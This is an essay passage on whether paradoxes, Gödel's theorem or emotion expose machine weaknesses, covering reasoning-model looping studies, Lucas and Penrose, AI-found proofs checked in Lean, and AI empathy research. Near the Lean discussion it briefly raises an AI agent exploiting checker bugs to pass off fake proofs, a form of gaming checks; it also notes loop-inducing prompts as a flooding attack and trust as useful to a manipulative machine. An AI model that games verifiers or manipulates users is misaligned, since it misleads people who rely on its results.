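The hero of "The General" destroyed a computer by asking it "Why?", which can't be answered without more information. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave models from 2024 and early 2025 hundreds of questions with the same flaw. Some asked for the value of a formula such as ln(a + b) without saying what a and b were. Others were school arithmetic problems with a necessary number removed. The right response is to point out the missing information and stop.

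Reasoning models handled problems with missing information badly, typically writing two to four times as much as they did for the complete versions. On arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,246 tokens when a number was missing and 1,226 when none was, and it declined to answer or asked for the missing number in only 16.5% of cases. GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning first, used 202 tokens and declined or asked in 46.9% of cases. Longer responses did not always mean worse results, since o1 used 838 tokens and had the highest rate, 55.7%. QwQ-32B performed worst, averaging nearly 8,000 tokens on formula problems and never declining to answer. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 worked for several minutes and replied that it was 2.

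The models often write early in their working that something is missing. They then go back to the question, guess at what the user might have meant, and question the guess. Fan and colleagues think this happens because the training of reasoning models does too little to encourage efficient thinking. Norman could not leave a question unanswered, and some of the best reasoning models of early 2025 had similar trouble, though in their case the result was a few minutes of wasted computing and a made-up answer.

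### Models that repeat themselves

Models do sometimes repeat themselves until they reach their output limit. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, compiled LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks likely to cause this. About half are long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The rest need many dependent steps, like moving a tower of 20 disks from one rod to another. The researchers counted a "statement loop" when a model kept repeating the same sentence or group of sentences.

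With ordinary settings, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into statement loops on 44.86% of the tasks (about 314). Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from 2025, did so on 0.29% (two tasks) with its thinking mode on. Claude more often produced endlessly repeated digits, at 4.43%. The small model's high rate depended heavily on its sampling settings. When Duan and colleagues made it pick less likely tokens more often, its statement loops fell to 3.86%. On a set of graduate-level science questions not chosen for their tendency to cause loops, the rate under the ordinary settings was 6%.

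LoopBench's "Logical Paradox" task has a misleading name, because its items are puzzles about what people know, which aren't self-contradictory. In the published example, sixteen logicians stand in a four-by-four grid, and each can see every number in their row and column except their own. A host announces that every row adds up to 50. For 35 rounds they all say that they don't know their own number, and then one of them works it out. The example is also faulty, because any logician could find their number in the first round by subtracting the other three in their row from 50. A model that has to explain the 35 rounds of ignorance has an impossible task, so faulty puzzles may have caused some of the loops.

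LoopBench's truth-teller puzzles are closer to the liar paradox. In one of them, 30 people stand in a circle and each says that exactly two of the next three people are lying. All 30 can be liars without contradiction, because then all three of the next three are lying and every statement is false.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a network trained on sensible text repeats itself, based on what is hard to learn. Suppose that good examples take the correct next step with probability 0.7 and return to earlier steps with probability 0.3, and that the model cannot tell the correct step from four wrong ones. The best it can do is divide the 0.7 equally among all five, giving each 0.14. Going back still has 0.3, so it is now the most likely choice. A model that always picks the most likely token will therefore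 go back, arrive at the same point, and go back again. Each repetition also makes the next one more likely.

This fits what Pipis and colleagues observed in open models on problems from a school mathematics competition. When the models always chose the most likely token, a version of OpenThinker3 with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose answers it was trained on looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones. Adding randomness mostly stopped the looping, but the small model's answers were still longer than the larger model's. Pipis and colleagues suspect that any model, however large, may loop on problems that are hard enough.

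Newer models still get stuck in repetition loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking Google's Gemma 4 models for a long list of facts reliably triggered loops. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts. In one answer, the first 47 entries were mostly right, and every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans. The larger models sometimes spent thousands of tokens going back and forth over a fact they couldn't recall.

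The researchers partly repaired the flaw by changing a small number of components inside each of the four models. This cut loops on new prompts and fresh runs from 46 in 384 to 12, with no measurable loss on general tests. In the smallest model, reversing the effect of a single neuron stopped the loops on the original prompts. A screenwriter could not have used this weakness, because it is less dramatic than a paradox, varies from one model to the next, and can be reduced by the model's owner once it is known.

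The newest systems in any of these experiments are those the blogger tested in July 2026. It is still unknown how often the leading models released since then loop or see contradictions that aren't there. Comparisons between weak and strong models suggest that they do so less often, but probably still sometimes.

None of these failures disabled a machine. A chatbot service handles each conversation as a separate computation, so a loop in one uses up that conversation's allowance without affecting the next user. Norman's collapse disabled thousands of androids because the writers had made him the mind of them all. Duan and colleagues point out that somebody could in theory exhaust a service's computing capacity by sending it many questions that cause loops. But such an attack relies on volume, like flooding a website with requests, and the operator can respond by lowering limits or blocking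 the sender.

Getting stuck is more dangerous when a model controls equipment. If a model running a building's air supply spent ten minutes on a question about seahorses, the people inside could be in the same danger as the two men in Dickson's weather station, whose computer was busy with a paradox. Engineers have long used a separate timer to deal with programs that hang. If the timer doesn't receive a signal every few seconds, it restarts the program or hands control to a simpler backup.

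## Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The paradoxes in these stories and experiments disable hardly any real machines, but some philosophers have thought that a relative of the liar paradox reveals an ability that every machine lacks. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that for any machine there is a truth of arithmetic that it cannot produce but that a person can see is true, and he concluded that minds are not machines. His argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

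### Gödel's theorem and the sentence G

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all specified exactly enough that a computer could check whether a given text is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its denial. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove.

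Gödel built such a sentence. Call the system S.

1. Give every formula and every proof in S a number, much as a computer stores text. Checking a proof is then a calculation, so "formula number n has a proof in S" is a statement of arithmetic, although a very long one.
2. Write a formula with a blank, x: "Formula number x, with the number x in its blank, has no proof in S." This formula has a number too. Call it k.
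3. Put k in the blank. The result, G, states that formula number k, with k in its blank, has no proof in S. But formula number k with k in its blank is G itself.

So G states that G has no proof in S. Suppose that S proved it anyway:

1. S contains a proof of G.
2. Checking that proof takes a finite calculation, which S can reproduce. So S also proves that G has a proof.
3. That contradicts G, so S has proved both G and its denial and is inconsistent.

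So if S is consistent, it has no proof of G. G states exactly this, so G is true. (Showing that S also cannot prove the denial of G requires a slightly stronger assumption, but in 1936 Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence for which consistency is enough.) G does not lead to a contradiction as the liar sentence does, which would have to be both true and false, because a sentence can be true and still have no proof in a particular system.

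### What Lucas inferred

Lucas reasoned that a machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite number of types of operation and starts from a finite number of assumptions. In principle, someone could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and whatever the machine produces as true would be a theorem of that system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has its own Gödel sentence, G, which it can never produce as true. Yet anyone who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas called this sentence "the Achilles' heel of the cybernetical machine".

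This is close to a paradox ending, since one well-chosen sentence exposes a weakness in any machine, however powerful. But the machine doesn't break down; it keeps producing theorems without ever proving G.

An engineer could add G to the axioms, but that would create a different machine with a new G. Lucas also considered a machine with a built-in rule for adding such sentences endlessly. That rule is part of the machine's finite description, so the improved machine still has a G. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine and he finds something it can't do. Each time the opponent changes the machine, Lucas may look for another fault.

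Lucas cared about whether a mind and a machine could be the same thing, and he did not claim that G would help anyone win a fight with a machine. He wrote that machines are undoubtedly superior to minds in some respects and that the question they cannot answer is niggling, even trivial. He therefore made only one of the two claims in a human-advantage belief, that the machine lacks something.

### Turing's answer to the "mathematical objection"

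Alan Turing had already discussed this use of Gödel's theorem in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", where he called it the mathematical objection. He replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that catching out one machine would not mean "triumphing simultaneously over all machines".

Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat every machine at once. If the mind is a machine, he argued, it is one particular machine, and his method works against whichever one his opponent names.

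That answers Turing's remark about a single triumph, but any outsider, human or not, has the advantage Lucas describes. Suppose that machine B has an axiom stating that machine A is consistent. B can then prove A's G, which A can't. By Lucas's reasoning, this shows that B is not A, but B is still a machine. To show that people are different, Lucas needs them to know that A is consistent, not just assume it as B does.

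Turing also suggested that machines above a certain complexity might behave quite differently from simple ones, as a nuclear pile does above its critical size. Lucas accepted that a complicated enough arrangement of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, but wrote that it would then no longer be "a machine within the meaning of the act". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if Lucas is right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human being. But his concession means that somebody might still build an artificial mind, though Lucas would not call it a machine.

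In a retrospect also titled *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained why he had used Gödel's theorem instead of Turing's theorem about machines, which is easier to prove and applies to them directly. Gödel's theorem supplies a sentence that is true as well as unprovable, so Lucas could argue that a person can see the truth of something the machine cannot prove.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

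Gödel's proof shows that if S is consistent, then G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that a person who follows the proof learns only this conditional statement, which the machine can also prove by applying the same reasoning to S. If S could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, a result known as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The person can establish G when the machine cannot only if she knows that S is consistent.

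Sometimes that is very hard to know. Take the usual axioms of arithmetic and add one more, that for every whole number n from 1 upwards

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln H,

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. For n = 6 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and the right side is about 12.8. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the inequality holds for every n if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. That hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. If the inequality failed for some n, a calculation would prove it, and the system would contradict its own extra axiom. If it never fails, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. So this system's G is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is. In 1961 neither Lucas nor anybody else could see whether it was.

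Lucas knew that consistency was a difficulty for his argument, and answered that Gödel had ruled out only a formal proof of it inside the system. People, he said, can step outside the system and argue informally. He added that they must assume they are consistent to think at all, and can resolve to root out any contradiction they find. In later papers he argued that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency.

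None of this gives Lucas the knowledge he needs. Resolving to remove contradictions doesn't show that none are left, and an assumption that people have to make can still be wrong. If Lucas can take his opponent's word that the machine is consistent, another machine could too. An example in his own paper counts against him, because naive set theory was deeply embedded in common sense and still turned out to be inconsistent.

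The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument supports only a limit on self-knowledge. If a person is a machine, she can't know which one well enough to write down its program and also know that the program is sound. She could have this limit and still be a machine. Nobody has claimed to know the program for their own brain, which would be enormous.

### People who contradict themselves

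Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent machine that used classical logic could prove every statement, including its G, so Gödel's theorem would not limit what it could prove.

Lucas admitted that everyone is sometimes inconsistent but regarded these lapses as mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. People withdraw one of two contradictory statements when they notice the conflict, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything. He considered giving such a machine a rule for hiding its contradictions, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He thought this too arbitrary to count as reasoning, because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another.

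But a machine can contradict itself without asserting everything. Language models follow exact rules when they calculate the next token, yet the sentences they write are not theorems of a consistent system. The models make mistakes and contradict themselves, and can often correct an error when somebody points it out. Gödel's theorem does not prevent such a model from writing down a Gödel sentence and correctly explaining why it is true.

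Lucas would reply that a fallible machine that corrects itself is still subject to the theorem, because one can ask what it would assert after all its corrections. But his method requires a program that could list everything the machine asserts. If the machine can withdraw sentences later, there may be no program that lists the ones it will keep, and then the usual proof doesn't apply.

Treating human errors as malfunctions also makes the argument about an ideal mathematician who never makes a lasting error, rather than about real mathematicians, who sometimes publish false proofs. Perhaps no machine could match the ideal mathematician, but it doesn't follow that no machine could match a real person such as Lucas.

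### A sentence for Lucas

C. H. Whiteley's reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called the argument a kind of "logical conjuring-trick", although Whiteley did not maintain that minds are machines. He is best known for turning the trick on Lucas with a sentence like this one:

W: Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

If Lucas asserts W without contradicting himself, he has done what W states he cannot do, so he has asserted something false. If he can't assert it consistently, W is true, and Whiteley can easily point this out. Whiteley can then assert a truth that Lucas can't, but nobody would conclude that Whiteley has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

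A defender of Lucas can object that W is not much like G. G is a precise statement about whole numbers, whereas "consistently assert" is vague, and W may be as trivial as the fact that nobody can truthfully say "I am not speaking". Lucas gave a different defence in his original paper, arguing that a machine needs an extra part to take account of its own performance and so becomes another machine, while a conscious being can reflect on itself and remain the same being.

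The objection about vagueness has some force. W doesn't refute Lucas by itself, but it shows that a mind can be unable to assert a truth about itself without being inferior. The defence from consciousness is weaker because it assumes that minds differ from machines in this way, which is the point in dispute. Lucas observed at that point that his thesis was becoming "more a matter of conceptual analysis than mathematical discovery".

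### Penrose's version

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later version tries to avoid the need to examine a machine and certify that it is consistent. It uses the idea of a sound system, which proves only truths. Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency, because a system can prove something false without ever contradicting itself. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary, which in outline runs:

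1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.

But F′ was supposed to include everything I could work out by assuming that I am F. That assumption leads to a contradiction, so Penrose concludes that no such F exists.

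The weak point is line 2's claim that I know I am sound. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this claim leads to a contradiction on its own, even for a being that is not a machine. If so, the contradiction in Penrose's argument gives no reason to reject the supposition that I am F. Penrose answered doubts about human error by saying that mathematicians can correct their mistakes. He said that what matters is what they could in principle establish beyond doubt, which again replaces real mathematicians with ideal ones.

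Penrose then looked for a physical process that no computer could imitate. The encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument* reports that he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed a quantum theory of consciousness, and that most scholars reject the argument from Gödel's theorem. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, goes further than the usual objections by proving general theorems which imply that Lucas's own arithmetic would be inconsistent. Krajewski also points out that Gödel himself did not think his theorems alone showed that minds are not machines. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that it can never solve. He hoped the first was true but did not claim to have proved it.

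### The mathematics of 2026

The argument often comes with a more practical belief that machines calculate while people have mathematical insight. In 1961, supporters of this belief could point out that no computer had settled a famous open problem, but in 2026 AI systems helped to settle several.

One was the Jacobian conjecture, whose counterexample the blogger put to fourteen language models. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz independently verified the counterexample on 20 July, the day they give for its announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). According to them, the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The hard part was finding the formula, which is short enough to check by hand.

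Longer results need a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. The most popular is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

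The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Volunteers established that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept every step. The proof also shows that the system in the example with the inequality is consistent and that its G is true. People learned this from a proof that a mathematician and a language model had found together and that computers had checked.

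Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December. An operator here is a linear rule that moves the points of a space without stretching any of them beyond some fixed factor. Rotating a globe leaves its axis in place, and mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space, likewise maps some smaller closed subspace, containing more than the zero point, into itself. The counterexample is an operator with no such subspace. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch, found no gaps, and ran it through three checkers. The release credits the result to an internal Claude model, while Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

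Critics dispute how much of this to credit to machines. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. That seems a fair account of the Riemann proof. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried to resolve the hypothesis and failed, producing a lesser result along the way. But human guidance was not always so important. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's contrast with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

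De Toffoli and Duede complain instead, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that these proofs give people no insight. They think a proof should be something that people can share and understand. No one would learn much from reading 17 million lines of code, and a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. But the Jacobian counterexample fits on a line or two. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have also unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

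Their complaint is about what readers get from a proof. Insight, in the practical sense, is the ability to find an idea that solves a problem when routine calculation won't, and the belief that machines lack it is no longer tenable. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the most difficult human mental endeavour. The proofs don't show whether a model experiences anything when it finds an idea.

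They also do not refute Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people at much of mathematics and claimed only that each machine would be unable to prove one particular sentence, its own Gödel sentence G. A machine could prove every famous conjecture and still be unable to prove G. If his claim fails, it is because he cannot show that people know what they would need to know about consistency.

Lean shows how people deal with that problem in practice. It is a formal system of the kind Lucas described, so if it is consistent it has a G, but none of these results required it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a brief spate of bugs turned up in Lean's checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one try this without being told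 to. Others doubted Lean's underlying logic. Breitner found the disputed part plausible but did not think that was enough, and built a new checker called con-leche.

Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities describe this guarantee as holding "relative to set theory", so anyone who relies on it must trust set theory. Gödel's second theorem makes some outside assumption of this kind unavoidable. Mathematicians trust modern set theory largely because a century of heavy use has revealed no contradiction in it, and a machine could accept it on the same evidence.

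## "Alphaville" and the machine defeated by love

Few viewers could follow a Gödel sentence as the climax of a film, so writers who want a machine to lack something usually choose feeling. In Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965), a computer called Alpha 60 runs a city where it has banned love, poetry and the question "why". The Bible in every hotel room is a dictionary, and new editions leave out words that might stir emotion. One man is executed for weeping at his wife's death. Lemmy Caution, a secret agent from the "Outlands", comes to destroy Alpha 60 and to capture or kill its inventor, Professor von Braun. He falls in love with the professor's daughter Natacha, who doesn't know what the word "love" means.

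When Alpha 60 interrogates Caution and asks what lights up the night, he answers "poetry". It later condemns him to death, and he sets it a riddle, which Watkin quotes in *Michel Serres and film 4*. Caution describes something that never changes by day or night and whose past represents its future. He adds that "it advances in a straight line, yet it ends by coming full circle". He warns that if Alpha 60 finds the answer, it will destroy itself, because it will have become his kin and his brother. Soon afterwards the computer fails. The citizens stagger along the corridors and collapse, and Caution drives away with Natacha, who manages to tell him that she loves him.

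Critics usually attribute Alpha 60's defeat to a failure to understand. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Alphaville* describes Caution meeting the computer's logic with his own illogic, and Bright Lights Film Journal's *Technocratic Totalitarianism* describes a problem that the machine's limited concepts can't solve. But Caution warns Alpha 60 about what will happen if it does solve the problem.

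*Godard's best film* (Roud, 1965), a review from the year *Alphaville* was released, suggests a possible answer to the riddle. Roud noticed that circles stand for the computer's tyranny, from the spiral staircases to Alpha 60's remark that time is an endless circle. Caution believes in going straight ahead towards what one loves, and says that on arriving one finds one has looped the loop. The riddle uses the same image, so its answer is probably a person who lives like that, or the love that guides them. On this reading, Alpha 60 breaks down because it has understood what a human life is and can't remain what it was.

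Alpha 60 uses poetry too. Zissman (2017) points out in *KLUTE YOUR ENTHUSIASM (3)* that it borrows Jorge Luis Borges's words to describe time as a river, a tiger and a fire. Watkin finds both sides of the conversation poetic, and objects that Godard attacks a society of stark either-or choices by offering another one, between poetry and technology. Caution himself relies on technology as well as poetry, using a pistol to shoot his guards and kill the professor. Love saves Natacha but doesn't directly affect the computer.

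### Meg, Rayna and the Cybermen

In Madeleine L'Engle's novel *A Wrinkle in Time* (1962), the heroine, Meg, frees her small brother, Charles Wallace, through love alone. A being called IT controls him and everybody else on the planet Camazotz. Meg first tries to resist IT with anger, which only strengthens its hold on her. Then she realises that she has love, which IT lacks. She can't bring herself to love IT, so she concentrates on loving her brother, and he breaks free. IT goes on ruling the planet.

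L'Engle's villain IT is a living brain without a body, though readers often remember it as a computer. It lacks love because it wants everyone to be the same, not because it is a machine. Other writers have defeated aliens with paradoxes, so authors seem to give this kind of weakness to any cold and controlling enemy.

The *Star Trek* episode "Requiem for Methuselah" (1969) reverses the situation. Flint, a man who has lived for some 6,000 years, has built an android called Rayna to be his companion, and he manipulates Captain Kirk into awakening her ability to love. She comes to love both men, they fight over her, and she insists on choosing for herself. Unable to choose without hurting one of them, she dies. Rayna isn't an enemy anyone is trying to defeat. Like the robot in Asimov's "Liar!", she is in a situation where every possible action would cause someone pain.

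The Cybermen of *Doctor Who* are people whose brains were put into metal bodies, with a device that suppresses their emotions. In "The Age of Steel" (2006), the Doctor transmits a code that switches the device off, and the Cybermen realise what has happened to them and go mad with horror. In "Closing Time" (2011), they are converting a man named Craig when he hears his baby son crying. His feelings reverse the process and spread to the other Cybermen, whose heads explode. Craig says he blew them up with love, and the Doctor starts to object on scientific grounds but then agrees.

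These endings depend on three different claims:

- A machine cannot understand emotion.
- A machine that gains emotions breaks down.
- Emotion gives people a strength that decides the contest.

| Story | Machine cannot understand emotion | Gaining emotion breaks it | Emotion decides the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alphaville* | Until the riddle, perhaps | Yes, if Caution's warning is right | Partly, alongside a gun |
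| *A Wrinkle in Time* | Yes, though IT is a living brain | No | Yes |
| "Requiem for Methuselah" | No | Yes | There is no contest with Rayna |
| "The Age of Steel" | No, a device blocks it | Yes | No, a code does |
| "Closing Time" | No, a device blocks it | Yes | Yes |

The claims don't support one another. If a machine could never have feelings, nobody could destroy it by giving it some. A machine that fully understood feelings might still lose to people whose feelings made them braver or more loyal.

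### Can a machine understand emotion?

Godard modelled Alpha 60 on the Gamma 60, a computer that the French company Bull had announced in 1958. According to a history that Watkin quotes, Bull made twenty of them, and the buyers included the state electricity company and the railways. The machines processed data, and no program in 1965 could have explained why a man might weep for his wife.

The belief outlasted those machines. In 2019 the Topol Review, which the British government had commissioned to plan the health service's use of technology, concluded that empathy and compassion were essential human skills that AI could not replicate. Within five years, researchers were asking people to compare humans and AI on these skills.

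Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In two of the tests, the models had to identify what somebody is feeling. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for his most likely emotion are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. In the other three tests, the models had to choose how a person should handle their own or someone else's feelings. In a simple example from the University of Geneva's *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. The best response is for Michael to talk to his superior, rather than argue with the colleague, resent him in silence or steal an idea back.

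Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, and people had averaged 56%. Pure guessing would score about 27%. Most items have four or five options and one right answer, which gives a guesser 25% or 20%. On one of the tests the guesser does better, because it asks for two choices out of four, of which two are good, and gives half a point for each good one. Guessing there scores

(1/6 × 1) + (4/6 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 0) = 50%.

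The 56% comes from the studies that first validated the tests, not from a new group of people tested for comparison with the models. Participants in those studies were mostly students, university staff and paid online workers. The answers counted as right come from experts or psychological theories, so a high score shows agreement with psychologists, who may be wrong about Alfonso. The questions are also available online and could have been in the models' training data.

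The second half of the experiment makes memorisation a less likely explanation. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took both the old and new versions. The two sets were equally difficult, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.46). To write each question, the model had to invent a situation, a best response and some tempting wrong answers.

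### Written sympathy

Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge of emotions, not the ability to reply to someone in distress. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in all. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from people and from a version of GPT-4. Participants read one human reply and one AI reply to each account, rated both for compassion from 1 to 5, and picked the better one.

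The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers in the first two experiments, and from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis helpline in the last two. GPT-4's replies scored higher in all four. In the third experiment, they averaged 4.08, compared with 3.47 for the helpline volunteers' replies. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. Participants in the fourth experiment also found its replies more understanding, validating and caring.

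The comparison favored the machine in some ways. The volunteers had trained to talk to callers on the telephone, where they can hear a voice shake and ask another question, but here they had to write a single reply. The raters were also judging replies to other people's stories, and a reply that looked compassionate to them might have felt different to someone whose own father had died.

Medical research has produced similar evidence. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses and other staff using real patients' questions or complaints. The chatbots' replies got significantly higher empathy ratings in 13 studies. The other two, both in dermatology, favoured the humans. Thirteen of the 15 studies had data that could be combined, giving an estimated difference of 0.87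 standard deviations in the chatbots' favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, the gap between a random chatbot reply and a random human one averages 0.87 standard deviations, and the gap itself has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, in the same units. The chatbot's reply would then be rated higher about 73% of the time, which is a large advantage, but the human reply would still be rated higher about 27% of the time.

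The estimate is less reliable than its precision suggests. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias serious in six of the 15 studies and moderate in the other nine, and all but one study used an unvalidated measure of empathy, often a single question. Every comparison used written text, and the raters were usually doctors, students or patients standing in for the person who had asked. Four studies took their questions from Reddit, where people get free answers from strangers, and doctors answering there may not take the time to express sympathy. In the earliest of these studies, raters called 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers.

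Length also matters. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers seemed more empathetic than those of the surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers were not significantly better. Some of ChatGPT's advantage may therefore come from writing longer answers than people are willing to write. For a patient who wants to feel heard, the extra length may be part of empathy.

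All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the combined estimate covers only ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but there is little reason to think that later models write worse replies. For written language, the claim that machines cannot understand emotion is false in the sense that matters to a contest, because models can identify what a person is probably feeling and suggest what would probably help. This conclusion does not extend to faces, voices or long acquaintance, which the experiments left out.

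The claim may still be true if it is about having feelings. In one test item, a boss ignores a finished project and complains about neglected work, and the test-taker is told, "You are very irritated". The good answers are to accept that bosses are never fully satisfied and to think about the client's praise. A model can choose both without being irritated, much as a doctor can treat an illness she has never had. In the University of Geneva's announcement, Mortillaro said the results suggest that these systems "not only understand emotions" but grasp what emotionally intelligent behaviour means. The paper itself concludes only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions.

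### People prefer a human who cares

People rate the same text lower when they believe an AI wrote it, which is known as the label effect. In the experiment with the helpline volunteers, GPT-4 led by 0.83 points among participants who didn't know who had written each reply, and by 0.38, less than half as much, among those who did.

The labels in that experiment were true. Other researchers have used false labels to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing, and *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) summarises their results. In one experiment, people described their own difficult situation and received a reply. They felt more heard if an AI had written the reply, and also if they believed a human had written it. In another, an AI wrote every reply, and people found the replies labelled as human more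 empathetic. They liked these replies less if they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them.

Wenger and colleagues then let people choose between human and AI replies. In their first experiment, 152 participants imagined twenty painful events, such as arriving to visit a father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each event, they picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were always true. They chose the human deck 57% of the time but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale.

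Three more experiments gave the same result, with people choosing the human source 58%, 62% and 58% of the time. The AI's lead in the ratings fell to about 0.2 points when the human replies came from selected writers and helpline volunteers. In the last experiment, participants described events from their own lives, and a person or ChatGPT-4o wrote back within about a day. The AI's replies were still rated higher, by 0.26 points.

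Nobody is sure why people choose the source whose replies they rate lower. They may want to matter to someone, and a machine's reply can't give them that, however well written. The AI did not reliably score higher than good human writers on how authentic a reply felt or how connected participants felt to the responder. But participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies, which is evidence against this explanation, since effort ought to be a sign of caring. The preference for humans is also mild. Indifferent people would choose the human half the time, and in two of the four experiments about a quarter of participants chose the AI more often than not.

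A cautious reader could take some comfort from this, since people value a person's care for reasons other than its quality. But wanting human care gives people no power over the machine.

### Does emotion protect people?

Meg wins because love puts her brother out of IT's reach. Emotion would work like that against a real machine only if it made people harder to control. No experiment has tested this in an actual struggle between people and an AI, but research on how people respond to chatbots is relevant.

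In 1966, a year after *Alphaville* showed audiences a computer that could not cope with human feeling, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. ELIZA could not understand the words, but people still confided in it. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In this case, human feeling made the users vulnerable rather than the computer.

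Today's systems invite far more of this. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite evidence that people may disclose more to a chatbot because it doesn't seem to judge them, and that disclosure increases trust and the sense of intimacy. In one experiment, talking about emotions for 25 minutes benefited people whether they believed their partner was a person or a machine. That is welcome if the machine is there to help, but the same trust and private information would be very useful to a manipulative machine.

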